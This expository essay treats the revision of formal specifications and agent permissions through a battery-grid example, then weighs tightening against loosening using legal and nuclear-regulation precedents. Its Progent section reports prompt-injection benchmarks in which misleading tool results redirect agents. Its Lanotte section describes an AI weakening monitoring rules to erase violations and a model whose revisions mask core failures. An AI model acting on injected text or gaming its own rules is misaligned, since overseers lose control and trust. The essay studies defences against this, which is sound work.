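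A controller with behaviours M satisfies an ordinary specification S if M ⊆ S. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of sets of behaviours, and the controller satisfies it if M ∈ H. Removing behaviours from M never violates an ordinary specification that M already satisfies, but it is certain to preserve a hyperproperty only if H is *subset-closed*, meaning that H contains every subset of each set in it. The requirement that each charging time be possible at either level of demand is not subset-closed.

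The problem also affects averages. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a requirement that the mean response time over all executions be at most one second. A restriction that rules out the quickest executions can push the mean above this limit, even though no execution has become slower.

Some confidentiality requirements do survive refinement. *Observational determinism* requires that any two executions that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. Removing executions cannot create a pair that differs, so this requirement is subset-closed. A rule that the batteries always charge at 1 a.m. would satisfy it and reveal nothing. That rule also tightens the original specification, so knowing that a change is a tightening is not enough to tell whether it leaks information.

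The original specification let the controller charge at either time, but this protected confidentiality only weakly because it did not require the controller to choose at random. A controller that chose according to demand would have complied. The parties should write confidentiality into the specification as a separate requirement. Adding the proposal to set the time by demand would then make the specification unrealizable, and the parties would discover the conflict before adopting the proposal.

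Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, show how such leaks arise in operating systems that run programs on several processors at once. In their example, one program may send messages to another but must not receive information back. An implementation that tells the sender when the recipient's queue is full passes an ordinary refinement check against a secure specification, even though the recipient can signal to the sender by letting its queue fill up. The team found two hidden channels in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep programs separate, and proved a revised design secure. Besides ordinary refinement, their method checks that each step of the implementation respects the security policy, and this took little extra effort in their case studies. For AI systems, *HyPOLE* (2026) uses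 hyperproperties to guide the training of several agents that each see only part of their environment.

### Which proofs carry over

A proof that the controller meets S shows that M ⊆ S. If the parties loosen S to S′, then S ⊆ S′, so M ⊆ S′. For example, a proof that charge never falls below 20% also proves that it never falls below 10%. If the parties raise the floor to 30%, the verifier needs a new proof and may find that the controller fails.

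Tightening a specification therefore requires new proof work, and perhaps a new controller, even though it adds protection. Loosening it reduces protection, but the existing proof still holds, so the parties need some way other than verification to decide whether the change is wise. If they also replace the controller with one that takes advantage of the looser rules, they will need a new proof, but only that the new controller meets those rules.

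Other results carry over in the opposite direction:

| What the parties know about S | Still true after a tightening? | Still true after a loosening? |
|---|---|---|
| This controller meets S | Not necessarily | Yes |
| This controller breaks S | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Some controller can meet S | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Every behaviour in S has some further property | Yes | Not necessarily |

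The last row matters to people who rely on the specification without running the controller. Suppose the consumer body has shown that batteries kept above 20% will last 15 years, and has based its estimate of bills on that. If the floor is lowered, the proof about the controller still holds, but the estimate is no longer justified. Andrew (2025), in *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications*, lists the effect of weakening one component's guarantees on the rest of a system as a question for further research.

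Andrew mainly addresses what to do when a proof fails because the system has deteriorated. A drone with four working rotors can land in high or low wind, but after losing a rotor it can land only in low wind. Andrew's algorithm starts with the property the designers want, looks for a counterexample, loosens the property to allow it, and repeats until the property holds. For the drone, the result is "if the wind is low, the drone can land". The designers also set a critical property that any acceptable result must imply, which prevents the algorithm from loosening the original property so far that it no longer guarantees anything useful.

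### Removing a prohibition

The parties can forbid an event only by excluding every behaviour that contains it. They can permit it by allowing just some of those behaviours, so they must also decide which ones to allow.

Suppose the specification includes two rules about repairs to the batteries. The night rule requires a human on site for night work, and the storm rule bars humans from the site during storms. Together they forbid night work in storms, though neither does so alone. The grid operator wants to permit such work so that urgent repairs don't have to wait.

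| Change | Night work in a storm with a human on site | Night work in a storm with nobody on site |
|---|---|---|
| None | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Exempt storms from the night rule | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Exempt night work from the storm rule | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Make both exemptions | Allowed | Allowed |

All three changes loosen the specification. Exempting storms from the night rule lets machines work unattended, and exempting night work from the storm rule exposes a person to the weather. Neither exemption refines the other. A vote to "permit night work in storms" would leave the parties with no agreed specification, so they need to vote on the wording of the rules.

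Lawyers face the same difficulty in *derogation*, the removal of a norm from a legal code. *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (Alchourrón and Makinson, 1981) studies it mathematically. If the unwanted prohibition follows from several regulations together, there may be several *remainders*, the largest parts of the code that no longer imply it. In the example, one remainder keeps only the night rule and the other keeps only the storm rule. Alchourrón and Makinson showed how a ranking of the regulations can be used to rank the remainders and select one. If the parties give priority to the storm rule because it protects staff, they keep it and drop the night rule.

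This work led to a general theory of how to change a body of beliefs. In 1985, Alchourrón and Makinson joined Peter Gärdenfors to produce what is now called the AGM model, after their initials (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*). *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model's operations correspond to changes in law. *Expansion* adds a belief, as enactment adds a rule to a code. *Contraction* removes a belief, as derogation removes a rule. *Revision* adds a belief while keeping the whole consistent, as an amendment does.

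Deleting whole rules can remove too much. Without the night rule, machines could work unattended on calm nights too, which nobody had proposed. Andrew similarly criticises belief revision for discarding beliefs when it could weaken them. Maranhão and colleagues describe a *refinement* operator, unrelated to the refinement order, that keeps a weaker version of a rule by adding an exception. The exemptions in the table work the same way.

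Adding a norm is straightforward only if it is compatible with the existing ones. Maranhão and colleagues imagine a code in which Brasília is the capital of Brazil and the federal administration must be in the capital. A new rule then requires the administration to be in Rio de Janeiro. Resolving the conflict means dropping the rule about the capital, the rule about the administration, or both. Lawyers usually prefer rules from a higher authority, later rules and more specific rules, but these preferences can conflict when a later rule contradicts an earlier but more specific one. In a formal specification, a conflicting addition may make the whole specification unrealizable. The parties trying to tighten it then have to decide which of the old rules to relax, and they may disagree.

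The way the parties write the rules also matters. Maranhão and colleagues show that the same amendment can have different results in two codes with the same consequences. For example, one battery specification might say that charge never falls below the reserve level and define that level as 20%. Another might add, redundantly, that charge never falls below 20%. If the parties raise the reserve level to 30%, both specifications tighten, but if they lower it to 10%, only the one without the redundant rule loosens. Redundant restrictions therefore make a specification harder to loosen but no harder to tighten, even when the same voting rule applies to loosening and tightening.

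## Agents whose permissions shrink automatically and grow only with approval or evidence

Some software lets a program give up permissions but never take them back. The operating system OpenBSD does this with a system call named pledge. According to the manual page *pledge(2)*, the system's functions fall into about three dozen groups, such as reading files or using the network, and a program calls pledge to name the groups it will still need. If it later attempts an operation from another group, the system usually kills it. The program can call pledge again with a shorter list, but it can't regain a permission it has given up.

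The restriction applies to one running program. If that program starts another, the new one runs without any pledge unless the first set limits for it in advance. A one-way rule like this limits only the programs it covers, so a program can sometimes get around it by starting a new one.

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) describe an access token for cloud services that works similarly. Anyone who holds a token can add conditions to it without contacting the service. For example, a storage service issues a token for all its blocks of data. The holder adds "only blocks 100 to 500" and passes it on, and the next holder adds "read only". The service grants only requests that meet every condition.

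The recipient of a token can't remove its existing conditions, because each new signature is made using the previous one as the key. The service has a secret key K and signs the original token with s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). HMAC turns a key and a message into a short code, and working out the key from the code is infeasible. To add a condition c₁, the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and passes on s₁ in place of s₀. The recipient can add another condition using s₁ as the key, but would need s₀ to remove c₁. The service knows K, so it can recompute the chain of signatures to check the token.

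A recipient who needs wider access has to ask someone who still holds a wider token. This is awkward for an AI agent, which often discovers what a task requires only after starting it.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets an agent's permissions grow as well as shrink, but treats growing and shrinking differently. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and enforces a policy P, a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to particular tools with particular arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows, and rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it. A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows.

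1. A language model reads the user's request and writes an initial policy for the task.
2. The agent proposes a tool call, and Progent runs it or blocks it. If Progent blocks the call, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.
3. After a call, the language model decides whether the policy might need to change. It does so without seeing the result of the call, which could contain misleading text from an outsider.
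4. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy, P′.
5. An SMT solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P). If so, the update is a narrowing and takes effect at once. If not, it is an expansion and waits for an approver, which can be a person or a preset rule.

A change that both adds and removes permissions counts as an expansion because it allows at least one new call. Progent does not split the change, so its restrictions have to wait too.

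Between approvals, the sets of allowed calls can only shrink:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*. It does not depend on the language model being right or honest, because a model that has misunderstood the task can propose a bad permission but cannot grant it.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The task turns out to be summarizing the user's recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account.

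| Policy | What the agent has just learned | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | The user's request | Allows a search for Alice's email | Initial policy |
| P₂ | The to-do list | Adds reading recent emails, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack | Expansion, needs approval |
| P₃ | The user's Slack name | Allows posts only to that name | Narrowing, applies at once |
| P₄ | The contents of the recent emails | None | Same as P₃ |

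The agent never gets permission to send email because the task does not require it. If the recent emails misled the model into proposing that permission, the solver would classify the update as an expansion and the approver could refuse it.

### How much of the protection comes from approval

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which outsiders try to redirect an agent while it works. With agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. On ASB, which has ten other scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as good at their legitimate tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, 6.8% of attempts succeeded on AgentDojo without Progent and 0.5% with it.

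Approval contributed nothing to the main results, because the researchers simulated a careless user who accepted every expansion. On AgentDojo, the initial policy cut the rate to 2.5% without any updates, so most of the protection came from starting with a short list of permissions.

The researchers also compared four ways of handling policy updates on AgentDojo. Accepting every expansion let agents complete more tasks than keeping the initial policy fixed, and was also slightly more secure because the updates included narrowings. Applying only the narrowings was the most secure automatic setting. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. This result depends on a careful reviewer who would, for example, never allow payments to an unrestricted list of recipients.

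Only 6% of updates expanded permissions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. The figure might be higher elsewhere, because a standing policy in these tests let agents use harmless read-only tools from the start without requesting them.

Several parties can each add a standing policy of this kind, ranked by priority. Progent checks the highest-ranking policy first, and goes to the next only if the first neither explicitly allows nor explicitly forbids the call. A lower-ranking policy can therefore allow a call that the higher one does not mention, although Shi and colleagues state that the combined policies allow only calls that the highest-ranking policy allows. A lower-ranking policy cannot override anything that a higher-ranking one explicitly allows or forbids. If the grid operator ranked above the hospital trust, the trust could not restrict anything the operator had explicitly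 allowed.

### Changes that break a workflow

Progent applies narrowings without review because they only remove permissions, but removing one can stop an agent from doing its job. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, check for this failure. They require that a revision preserve every sequence of calls, or workflow, that the old policy admitted:

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)

Adm(P) is the set of sequences of declared calls that P admits. The inclusion is the reverse of Progent's, so a revision fails if it removes any of these sequences.

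Widening a permission can also break a workflow if permissions get used up. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once and its second lets it delete file A once, so it can delete A and then B. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. The system counts each call against the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the first permission and leaves none for B. The agent can now delete A twice, which it could not do before. Comparing single requests would class this change as a loosening, because each deletion is still allowed on its own, but comparing whole sequences shows that it is mixed.

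A better rule for choosing which permission to use up would not always help. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each works once. When the agent asks for A, the system has to use up one of them before it knows whether B or C will come next. Either choice blocks one of the two possible workflows, A then B or A then C.

Agenra certifies a revision if it can show that, at every stage of every sequence, the new permissions can cover any call that the old ones could. Raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, and swapping two neighbouring permissions that never cover the same call all pass by construction. For other changes, the proof assistant Lean checks a proposed correspondence between the old and new quotas. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 test revisions. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that did not.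 It also certified a real change, in which an open-source app builder raised its free quota from five messages to ten. Because the researchers wrote the test revisions themselves, the results do not show how often developers' changes would pass.

A revision can preserve every workflow and still be unsafe. In one test, an agent is allowed to send a report to Alice once. Raising the limit to two passes Agenra's check because the agent can still do everything it could before, but it can now also send the report a second time. The check therefore complements approval for new permissions. The parties could use both, and send a tightening to a reviewer whenever it would break a workflow someone relies on.

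### From tool calls to effects in the world

Narrowing permissions automatically suits tool calls because blocking a call usually changes nothing. In the Slack example, a mistaken narrowing would at worst stop the summary from being posted.

A mistaken narrowing could do more harm on the power grid. Suppose Progent governed the battery controller's commands. Its language model might misread a maintenance notice and withdraw permission to discharge the battery next to a hospital. The solver would correctly class the change as a narrowing, so it would take effect at once. If a line fault then cut off the hospital, the controller could not send it power and would break R3, the rule that hospitals always have a supply. Restoring the permission would need approval, possibly during the blackout.

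In this case, the specification has not changed, but the controller can no longer meet it. Before narrowing the controller's permissions, the parties would need the verifier to confirm that the remaining commands are enough to satisfy all three rules. They would need a similar check before automatically tightening the specification itself, since the tighter version might be unrealizable.

Comparing which commands are allowed also reveals little about which effects are allowed. Discharging a battery for an hour may be harmless at night but take its charge below R1's 20% floor in the evening. The effect depends on demand and the battery's starting charge, so comparing effects requires a world model. Progent doesn't need one because its policies concern only the calls themselves.

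The controller would also run for years, whereas a Progent policy lasts for one task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, reports that research on longer-lived agents has focused more on how they accumulate and retrieve information than on how to govern or revoke what they keep.

### Revisions that need evidence

Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, considers rules about events over time, which are closer to the rules for the grid. They have the form "whenever A happens, B follows within a set time, with at least a set probability". One example is a hospital monitor that checks whether staff respond to low-oxygen alarms within a time limit. If staffing or sensors change, the old limit may no longer fit. But an AI that could rewrite the rule freely might eliminate violations just by weakening it.

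In Lanotte's design, an AI proposes revisions and a separate program, the governor, decides whether to adopt them. Each rule has a fixed core and an adaptive part that the AI may rewrite:

trigger = core trigger **or** adaptive trigger

response = core response **and** adaptive response

For the grid, the core trigger might be "a line fault cuts off a hospital" and the core response "batteries supply the affected district". The AI's adaptive trigger is joined to the core trigger with "or", so a hospital fault triggers the rule whatever the AI writes. Its additions to the response are joined with "and", so batteries must still supply the district. If the trigger used "and" instead, the AI could add an impossible condition so that the rule never applied, and if the response used "or", it could add a condition that always holds, so that doing nothing would be enough.

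The AI can also change the time limit and the required probability, within a range the designers set. These changes can tighten or loosen the rule, and the same test applies either way.

The test uses only new data. Once the governor has selected a candidate, it monitors the candidate alongside the existing rule and counts only cases that begin after the selection, so the AI cannot fit its proposal to the data that will judge it. If a share p̂ of the first q cases succeeded, the governor calculates a cautious lower estimate of the success rate:

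L = p̂ − √( ln(π²q² / 6δ) / 2q )

The candidate passes when L reaches the required probability. δ limits the chance of a wrong acceptance, and the q² corrects for checking again after every new case. Without this correction, repeated checking gives a bad candidate many chances to pass by luck. In simulations where the true success rate was 89.9% and the requirement was 90%, an ordinary test repeated after every new case accepted 190 of 1,000 candidates, while Lanotte's test accepted none. Lanotte also divides a fixed error budget among successive revisions, so the total chance of a wrong acceptance stays below a set limit however many revisions there are.

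A revision applies only to later cases. If a fault happens while the limit is three seconds, a response after six seconds is still a violation, even if the limit rises to eight seconds in the meantime.

This kind of evidence is a weak safeguard against loosening, because looser rules are easier to support. Batteries that respond within three seconds also respond within eight, so the data can show that the system meets an eight-second limit, but not that eight seconds is soon enough for a hospital. Only the designers' fixed range protects against a limit that is too long.

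### When a good average hides failures

A fixed core does not ensure good performance in the cases it covers. Suppose 1% of line faults cut off a hospital, and the batteries fail every time this happens but succeed for every other fault. The overall success rate is 99%, which easily passes a 90% requirement. In general,

p = w × p_core + (1 − w) × p_other

where w is the share of cases that are protected. When w is small, p_core has little effect on the average. Lanotte calls this *masked core failure*, and prevents it by requiring the protected cases to pass a separate test of their own.

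To demonstrate the problem, Lanotte trained a model to propose the revisions with the best overall success rate, without showing it the rate for protected cases. Lanotte then simulated data in which every protected case failed and every other case succeeded, with 200 runs for each share of protected cases.

| Protected share of cases | Accepted on the overall average alone | Accepted with both tests |
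|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0 |
| 3% | 200 | 0 |
| 5% | 200 | 0 |
| 7% | 167 | 0 |

The other 33 runs at 7% ended before there was enough data to accept the revision. Total failure is an easy case for the second test, so milder failures are more informative. With a protected share of 20% and a protected success rate of 80% or 88%, the revision was accepted in all 100 runs when only the average was tested, and in none when both tests were used.

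The second test can also block good revisions. When the protected success rate was 92%, above the required 90%, the governor still accepted none of the 100 candidates within 150,000 time steps. At 95% it accepted all of them, typically after 4,177 protected cases.

Lanotte also simulated 30,000 low-oxygen alarms, a tenth of them critical. The AI proposed extending the time limit for a response from three units to eight. Staff met the longer limit for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones. The governor would have accepted the change after 3,321 alarms if it had tested only the average, but it never accepted the change when it used both tests. Lanotte chose the success rates rather than taking them from patient records.

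Evidence about rare events takes a long time to collect. With a 90% requirement and a 1.25% chance of error, the governor needs 928 protected cases even if every one succeeds. A grid where faults cut off a hospital ten times a year would take about 93 years to produce that many. The governor tests only one candidate for each version of the rule, so a candidate that never passes also blocks every other revision.

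The parties could get more cases from a simulation, but the evidence would depend on their world model. Lanotte warns that a model can be accurate overall and still be wrong about a small group. If protected cases are 1% of the total, an overall error of 0.1 percentage points could mean an error of about 10 percentage points for those cases.

Even with enough real cases, the governor's test covers only past events. If the operator plans to retire a power line next month, past faults won't show how well the batteries will work without it. Someone who knows about the plan would need to be able to stop the revision.

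## Whether loosening should face a higher bar

The usual argument for making loosening harder is that wrongly loosening a specification can do more harm than wrongly tightening it. If the grid operator, the hospital trust and the consumer body wrongly forbid batteries to fall below 20% charge, customers pay a little more for electricity, but if they wrongly allow it, a hospital may lose power.

A short calculation gives the standard of evidence that this implies. Suppose that allowing a behaviour brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is not, and that forbidding it brings neither. If p is the probability that it is safe, allowing it is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

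p > L / (L + B)

With B = 1 and L = 99, the parties should allow the behaviour only if they are more than 99% sure it is safe.

Now suppose the rules already allow the behaviour and someone proposes to forbid it. Forbidding it avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)L and gives up an expected benefit of pB, so the parties should forbid it if p is below L / (L + B), the same 99% threshold as before. The threshold does not depend on the current rule. If the parties are 95% sure that a 10% floor is safe, they should refuse to lower the floor from 20%, and they should raise it if it is already at 10%.

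Unequal losses therefore justify strict rules, but they do not by themselves justify an unequal procedure. A party that applies the 99% standard when it votes has already allowed for the losses, and an extra hurdle for loosening would count them twice. The hurdle would also make the outcome depend on the starting rule. Suppose the parties on two grids loosen a rule only if they are more than 99.9% sure that the looser rule is safe, and tighten it only if they are less than 99% sure that the current rule is safe. Both are 99.5% sure that a 10% floor is safe. If one grid starts with a 20% floor and the other with a 10% floor, each keeps the floor it has, although the evidence is the same. Anyone who wants an unequal procedure needs a reason to treat these grids differently.

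The parties also have to estimate B honestly, because a mistaken prohibition can do as much harm as a mistaken permission. A 30% floor would have cut off the hospitals towards the end of a 12-hour blackout. If letting the batteries run lower can save as many lives as it puts at risk, B equals L and the threshold is 50%.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should lean towards a choice they can reverse later. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open *option value*.

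Suppose the parties are 99.5% sure that a 10% floor is safe, and a year of tests would show whether it is. The total benefit is 1, of which 0.1 comes in the first year and 0.9 in later years. If the floor is unsafe, the loss of 99 comes in the first year and is permanent.

- Lowering the floor now is worth 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.50.
- Waiting a year, and lowering the floor only if the tests show it is safe, is worth 0.995 × 0.9 ≈ 0.90.

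Waiting is better, even though the proposal passes the 99% test. Lowering the floor at once is better only if p > L / (L + b), where b is the benefit lost by waiting a year. Here that threshold is about 99.9%.

The same calculation applies to a floor that is already at 10%, so the parties should raise it while the tests run. Irreversible harm therefore makes the standard stricter in both directions. It favours a higher bar for loosening only if loosening is harder to reverse than tightening. For example, once the floor falls to 10%, the operator might close a standby gas plant, and returning to 20% would then take years. The case for a higher bar also requires that the parties can learn while the behaviour remains forbidden. If only live operation can show whether a 10% floor is safe, they gain nothing by waiting, and a small trial would be better.

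Option value can also count against tightening. If one party can veto every loosening, the others may be unable to reverse a new restriction. A party that expects to learn more then has a reason to oppose restrictions it would have accepted on a trial basis.

### Pressure on the people who decide

Suppose the operator would profit from a lower floor and proposes one every year. Each time, there is a 5% chance that the other parties approve it when they should not. The chance that they make this mistake at least once in ten years is

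1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If nobody pushes as hard to tighten the specification again, a mistaken loosening stays in place. A stricter procedure that cut the yearly chance of such a mistake to 1% would reduce the ten-year chance to about 10%, though it would also block some loosenings that deserved to pass. Researchers could look for this kind of drift in successive versions of AI developers' safety policies.

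This argument depends on the pressure being mainly toward loosening. If the hospital trust proposed a higher floor after every blackout, while memories were fresh, mistaken restrictions could accumulate in the same way. The stricter procedure also has to withstand the pressure it is meant to correct, and an operator with enough influence to get a bad loosening approved may have enough to get the procedure repealed.

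### Knowledge behind existing rules

People who inherit a rule often don't know the reason for it. An engineer might have chosen the 20% floor after seeing batteries fail in cold weather, but never written down the reason. A newcomer who can't find a reason has only weak evidence that there was none.

That is a reason for care with any settled rule. It favours a higher bar for loosening only if more knowledge went into the restrictions than into the permissions. This is probably true of the battery specification, which allows whatever its rules do not forbid. Somebody chose each restriction, but nobody has considered most of the behaviours it allows. Cedar forbids whatever its rules do not permit, so each permission exists because somebody wanted it, and deleting one may break something its author knew about.

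The parties can reduce their dependence on inherited rules by recording the reason and the evidence for each one. Their successors can then check whether the reason still applies.

### The cost of changing course

Every change costs something in staff time, new settings and new proofs. If lowering the floor costs c₁ and raising it costs c₂, the parties should

- loosen when p > (L + c₁) / (L + B)
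- tighten when p < (L − c₂) / (L + B)

With B = 1, L = 99 and both costs at 0.5, they should loosen above 99.5% and tighten below 98.5%. Between those figures they should leave the rule alone, which stops them from switching back and forth whenever their estimate moves slightly. Past choices therefore have some legitimate influence on which rule applies, but the gap extends equally far on both sides of 99%.

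Switching costs favour a higher bar for loosening only if the cost of loosening, c₁, is larger than the cost of tightening, c₂. Often c₁ is smaller, because tightening needs a new proof and loosening does not. c₁ is large mainly when outsiders have relied on the restriction, as the consumer body did when it estimated bills.

### Equal treatment in the US Supreme Court

American courts have had to decide whether a government agency needs better reasons to remove a safety rule than to adopt one. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation required carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts, which fasten without any action by the passenger. Its safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in 99% of cars, and owners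 could permanently detach most of these belts. NHTSA concluded that the requirement would cost about $1 billion and might bring little benefit, so the agency withdrew it.

The manufacturers wanted courts to review the withdrawal as leniently as a decision not to regulate in the first place. An appeals court had instead required NHTSA to give especially convincing reasons, because it thought Congress had shown support for the rule. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) rejected both positions for the Supreme Court. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice, whether it adopts, amends or revokes a safety standard. White accepted that a settled rule carries a presumption in its favour, since it reflects the agency's informed judgement, but he said the presumption is against unjustified changes to current policy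 in either direction. He added that deregulation may be easier to justify in practice, because removing a rule can cost less than introducing one.

NHTSA lost under this neutral test. Its doubts were about detachable belts, and all nine justices agreed that it had failed to consider requiring airbags alone. Five also found that it had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. According to White, an agency may revoke a standard because of serious uncertainty, but should generally explain why it did not look for more evidence first. A court can therefore make an agency consider the value of waiting without setting a higher bar for loosening.

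In 2009 the Court applied the same test to a tightening. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had for years treated a single swear word on air as too fleeting to punish, but in 2004 it declared that even one could be indecent. An appeals court wanted the FCC to show why its old reasons no longer held and why the new policy was at least as good. Justice Scalia (2009), in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, writing for a five-to-four majority, held that an agency must acknowledge the change and have good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to prove that it is better than the old one. The agency must explain more if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

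Those two conditions best answer the objection that equal treatment ignores knowledge and switching costs. Agencies must address any earlier findings and reliance, whether they are tightening or loosening a rule. A fixed higher bar for loosening would apply even when nobody had relied on the restriction and the evidence for it had collapsed. The two cases also show why it is risky to assume that pressure always runs one way. The government reopened the car rule because the industry was struggling economically, whereas Scalia noted that Congress had pressed the FCC to be stricter.

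A duty to explain is only a limited defence against pressure, however, because agencies can often find respectable reasons for what they were pressed to do. The FCC did not need data on the harm from isolated swear words, because Scalia thought nobody could reasonably obtain such data. The Court has since stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes, but Bolinder (2026) argues that courts should still defer heavily when reviewing agencies' reasoning. Parties to a specification who relied on this test to resist a determined operator would need a more demanding version of it.

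### The reversal test

Another argument for equal treatment is that people tend to overvalue whatever rule they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. One of its examples is a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with more reliable service than the other, who chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the more reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

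Their test for this bias applies to any quantity that could be higher or lower. Someone who thinks that moving it one way would be bad should consider moving it the other way. If that also seems bad, they need to explain why no nearby value would be better. Few values are better than their neighbours on both sides, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

A party that opposes both a 10% floor and a 30% floor therefore has to explain why the floor should stay at 20%. Bostrom and Ord accept several reasons that may apply: the current value may have adapted to its conditions, the transition may do more harm than the new value does good, or the possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. They don't accept uncertainty alone as a reason, since a change can also turn out better than expected.

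A second version of the test helps separate transition costs from bias. Suppose the battery meters start reading ten points too low, so a controller that obeys the 20% floor actually keeps 30% in reserve. The parties change the rule to 10% to bring the true floor back to 20%. Years later, engineers repair the meters, and the true floor will fall to 10% unless the parties change the rule back. If they would be content to leave the rule at 10%, they don't think that 10% is worse than 20%, and their earlier objection to a lower floor was an objection to change. If they would restore 20%, they presumably have a reason other than familiarity.

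The reversal test is aimed at people who resist change in both directions. Someone who wants loosening to be harder may be willing to raise the floor, and would then pass the test. It is more telling to ask them whether they would still insist on 20% if the floor were now 10%. If so, they favour a strict rule and can argue for it under a procedure that treats tightening and loosening equally. If not, they need a reason why the rule's history matters, such as a gas plant having closed. The reversal test is also hard to apply to a rule like R3, which requires that hospitals always have power, because "always" leaves no stricter value to try.

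### Nuclear backfits and a higher bar for tightening

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to meet a special test before it tightens requirements on reactors it has already approved, under 10 CFR 50.109 (eCFR, *Backfitting*). A *backfit* is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new, amended or reinterpreted NRC rule after the plant has received its permit or licence. The NRC may require one only if a documented analysis shows a "substantial increase" in overall protection that justifies the cost, including downtime. The analysis may also have to consider whether the change would affect safety by making the plant more complex. The regulation contains no such test for withdrawing a requirement.

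The higher bar does not apply if a plant needs the change to comply with existing rules or to provide *adequate protection* of the public. The NRC must always order changes that adequate protection requires, and in an emergency it can act first and document its reasons afterwards. Cost can still influence the choice between two ways of providing the same level of protection. The 1985 version of the regulation left unclear whether cost could also affect what counted as adequate, and an appeals court struck it down in 1987. The present version dates from 1988.

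The NRC's guidelines give order, discipline, predictability and better use of resources as the reasons for the process. The argument behind them is quite strong. A company builds a plant on the terms of its licence, and rebuilding a finished plant costs far more than changing a drawing. The regulator does not pay for the changes it demands, so it may ask for too many. Each change can look worthwhile on its own, but together they can make the plant expensive and hard to operate. In the earlier formula, c₂ is large. With B = 1, L = 99 and c₂ = 2, the regulator should refuse a feature in a new plant if it is less than 99% sure the feature is safe, but should order the feature removed from an existing plant only if it is less than 97% sure.

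The case for a higher bar for tightening is strongest when protection is already adequate, because further restrictions then bring smaller gains. The NRC can use decades of experience with reactors to decide what counts as adequate, and it can raise that level without passing the cost test. The parties to the first specification for a new AI system may have no such baseline. If they copied the backfit rule without one, they would have to show that a tightening was worth its cost before they knew whether the existing rules were safe enough.

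The online code, as updated on 17 July 2026, shows the backfit rule in force and unchanged since July 2024. In January the NRC said that the rule also covers commercial facilities that do not generate power, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Targets Commercial Nukes for Safety Rule Tweaks* (2026). Government policy has been moving towards a still higher bar since May 2025, when an executive order told the NRC to set stringent thresholds for demanding design changes once construction has begun. The NRC responded in July 2026 by proposing a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would amend two related sets of licensing regulations. Under the proposal, the NRC could no longer order a change to a certified design just to make reactors more standardised, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC hoped to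 consider a final version around the end of 2026. In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reported that the first major reactor rule completed under the executive order was a separate one that lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor programmes.

On the same day as the July proposal, the NRC proposed to drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable". According to Power Magazine, officials told reporters that the principle had led to excessive caution at very low doses. If they are right, a standing duty to keep reducing risk can push a regulator towards tightening as steadily as profit pushes an operator towards loosening. But the officials were under presidential orders to speed up licensing, so the proposal is also evidence of pressure on regulators to loosen.

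### Facts that divide the three views

People who accept the same values for B and L can still disagree about procedure, because they disagree about the following facts.

| Fact in dispute | Favours a higher bar for loosening | Favours a higher bar for tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Which change is harder to undo? | Loosening, if the operator closes its standby plant | Tightening, if the operator has to rebuild equipment |
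| Which way does pressure push the people who decide? | Towards loosening | Towards tightening |
| Which existing rules did people think about most? | Restrictions | Permissions |
| Who has relied on the current rules? | People the restrictions protect | People who invested on the strength of the permissions |
| Is existing protection adequate? | Doubtful or unknown | Yes |

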